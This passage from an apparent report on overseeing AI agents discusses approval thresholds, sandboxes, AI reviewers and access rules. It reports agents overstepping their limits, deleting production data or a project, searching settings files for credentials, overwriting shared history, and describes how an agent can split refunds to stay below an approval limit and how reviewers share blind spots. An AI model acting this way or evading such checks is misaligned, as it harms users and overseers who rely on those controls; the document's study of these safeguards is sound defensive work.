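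The PocketOS deletion shows how this can go wrong. A company might classify deleting a storage volume as reversible because it has backups, but if the backups are in the same volume, the deletion removes them too. The action then passes with the 396 that need no approval, and nobody sees it until the data is gone. Whether a deletion is reversible can also depend on how it is made. Railway at the time delayed deletions made through its website but not through its API, so labelling "delete volume" as reversible would have been correct only for the website.

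Yan tested how well a language model sorts software tools by their consequences. When Yan simulated a rule that banned one type of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to that type, and wrongly stopped 4% of those that did not. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rates may be lower in ordinary use. Applied to the 400 actions, they would mean:

0.14 × 4 = 0.56 irreversible actions a day that nobody reviews

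0.04 × 396 ≈ 16 unnecessary requests a day

The reviewer would spend about ten minutes a day instead of two, still far less than 200. But an irreversible action would go through without review about every other day. Most of these would be harmless, because a permanent action can still be what the user wanted, but one could be the deletion of the production database.

A company can reduce this risk by treating every unclassified action as irreversible and by testing whether it can restore what an agent might delete. It can also make more actions reversible. After Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API, a mistaken volume deletion could be undone if somebody noticed it within two days.

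### Ways to ask less often

The 400-action example uses the simplest version of approval graded by risk. A sandbox works similarly, because the agent can act freely inside it and needs approval only to go outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox reduced approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. It also describes systems that assess the risk of each action and ask only about dangerous ones. In May 2026 these systems were still confined to research, although Claude Code's automatic setting now uses a similar approach.

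Asking for approval less often can let harmful actions through. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a simulation of attacks on agents, in which simulated users became more likely to approve each request as a session went on. When the system asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. In most of those sessions (25% of all sessions), the system allowed the harmful action without asking. The exact rates depend on the level of user fatigue assumed in the simulation.

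An agent can also stay below an approval threshold by splitting a payment. The shoe shop's refund agent needs approval for refunds above €100, but it could pay out €900 without approval by making ten refunds of €90. In the simulation, splitting payments always worked unless the total was limited, in which case it never did. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on combined actions one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. Such limits are simple for payments but much harder for the combined information discussed in NIST's paper.

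A second group in Yan's study set rules before the agent started. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the people who approved every action separately.

Permission rules set in advance protect people if they are willing to forbid an action outright. In the study, the few "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unwanted actions they covered. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they then approved two thirds of the requests that went too far. Having set the rules themselves may have made them feel that the agent was under control, but the study did not test this.

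A company can probably do this more easily than a consumer, because it can decide that no coding agent may ever delete production data. But people may turn off a strict rule when it blocks something they want done. In one report that Zhong and colleagues studied, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

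A company can start an agent with little autonomy and give it more after a period of good results. Shajari's system can also reduce an agent's autonomy. For example, a trading agent might lose its right to trade alone when the market becomes unstable, even if the agent hasn't changed, and regain it later. Shajari has tested the idea only in a simulated trading case.

Reliability takes a long time to prove when mistakes are rare. If an agent takes 300 irreversible actions without an error, that shows with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 1%. At four such actions a day, this takes 75 days. By then the provider may have replaced the model, and the company would have to start collecting evidence again.

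A record of approvals is also poor evidence that an agent is reliable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that someone who repeatedly approves the same kind of action may be tired rather than satisfied, so software should not treat those approvals as a lasting preference. At present, how much freedom agents get seems to depend more on the developer than on the work. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 28% of the variation, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%.

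### Review by another AI system

AI companies increasingly use one model to check another, because a program does not get tired. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's system, in which reading files and editing the user's own project need no review. A second model checks riskier actions before they run. It first does a quick check that blocks anything doubtful, then a slower one that reconsiders what the first blocked. If the second model refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

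In one case the reviewer is meant to block, which closely resembles PocketOS, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials without being asked.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The reviewer missed about nine of them (17%), but the sample is small, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 25%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a set of code changes does not give permission to overwrite a project's shared history.

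Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved the actions, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automatic reviewer. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because users chose their own setting and another model graded the harm, but the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment with paid testers.

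#### Shared errors

The strength of a second reviewer depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same action only 3% of the time:

0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 0.03

If both reviewers make exactly the same mistakes, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 17%. Critics of AI review expect a result closer to this, because models learn from similar data and often come from the same company. In Anthropic's tests, a Claude model reviewed other Claude models. A vague instruction that leads the agent to assume it has permission could mislead the reviewer too, and most of the misses Anthropic examined were of this kind.

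Anthropic tries to keep the reviewer's judgment independent of the agent's by showing the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations. This stops the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, but it does not remove blind spots that both models have from their training. Anthropic has not published a comparison with a reviewer model from another company, which would show how much the shared blind spots matter.

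A human reviewer's mistakes can overlap with the program's too. In the experiment with paid testers, the program missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, people should have refused about 16 of those if their mistakes were unrelated to the program's, but they refused only 6. Some dangerous commands evidently look harmless enough to get past both, so having a tired person review what the program allows would catch little.

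Bengio and colleagues are concerned that, as AI developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI within their own companies, people may find it hard to check whether the supervision works. Planted dangerous actions can test an AI reviewer just as they test a human one.

### Existing access rules in a finance company

Guda and colleagues' experience with agents that check credit applicants' identities suggests that ordinary access rules do not transfer easily to agents. Companies usually grant access by role, which a person may hold for years, whereas an agent may need only one customer's records for a few minutes.

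The company's access reviews found no agent that had abused its excess permissions, but in a regulated company the permissions were themselves a failure. Guda and colleagues argue that the company must not only record what an agent did but also be able to prove to an auditor that the agent could not have gone further.

Their solution was to check authorisation whenever an agent called a tool. Every call had to include the applicant's case number, and an agent could use only the tools its part of the work required. This allowed an auditor to reconstruct a decision from the case number alone, but the developers had to change every tool's interface.

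Requiring human approval can prevent harmful changes, but it can also delay corrections. In one case, the agents worked from an outdated policy because they had to wait for staff to sign off each new policy document.

The study covers one system, described by people who worked on it, and does not count the excess permissions. But the mismatch between lasting roles and short tasks is likely to occur wherever companies manage access by job. Banks also get little help from the main American guidance on the models they use. When regulators revised it in April 2026, they expressly excluded AI agents, calling them new and rapidly evolving.

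### What the controls cost

Strict controls make agents slower and sometimes useless. Zhong and colleagues found sandboxes that blocked software tests and other legitimate work, which pushed users to turn them off. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automatic reviewer complete about 25% more code changes than others, though this may be because the most active teams adopted it first.

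The finance company's experience shows that control and speed can be compatible. Before it used agents, an application typically took two to three days. With agents, about four in five were finished the same day, despite the additional checks. The rest went to human reviewers and took up to a week, so some applicants may have waited longer than before.

Making actions reversible seems to be the least disruptive safeguard. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without it and interrupted the user less. They also designed 11 tasks in which a command did hidden damage. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes.

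This fits what developers say they want. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers mentioned limits on what an agent can do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to reverse them. But a file system cannot reverse a payment or recall an email, and no system can make a leaked password secret again. Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified, and preventing them requires a control that applies before the agent reads the data.

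### When an agent misuses access it needs

Under least privilege, an agent still has the access its task requires, and it can misuse that access. Salerno and colleagues therefore want permission systems to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended.

In Yan's simulation, the agent read the user's bank transactions to help plan a travel budget. An agent that manages a person's finances may need to read those transactions every day, so a credential that blocked access to them would also block its normal work. The two uses differ in purpose, which the bank cannot see.

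The shoe shop's refund agent has the same problem. Suppose it starts approving every claim that a parcel never arrived, and pays 50 refunds of €60 to customers who received their shoes. It uses its own identity and a narrow credential, and no refund reaches the €100 limit. Nobody revokes its access because nothing looks unusual, and a backup cannot recover the €3,000.

The shop could find the mistake by comparing a sample of refunds with the courier's delivery records, or prevent it by making the payment system check those records first. Both require reliable logs and someone responsible for looking at them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.
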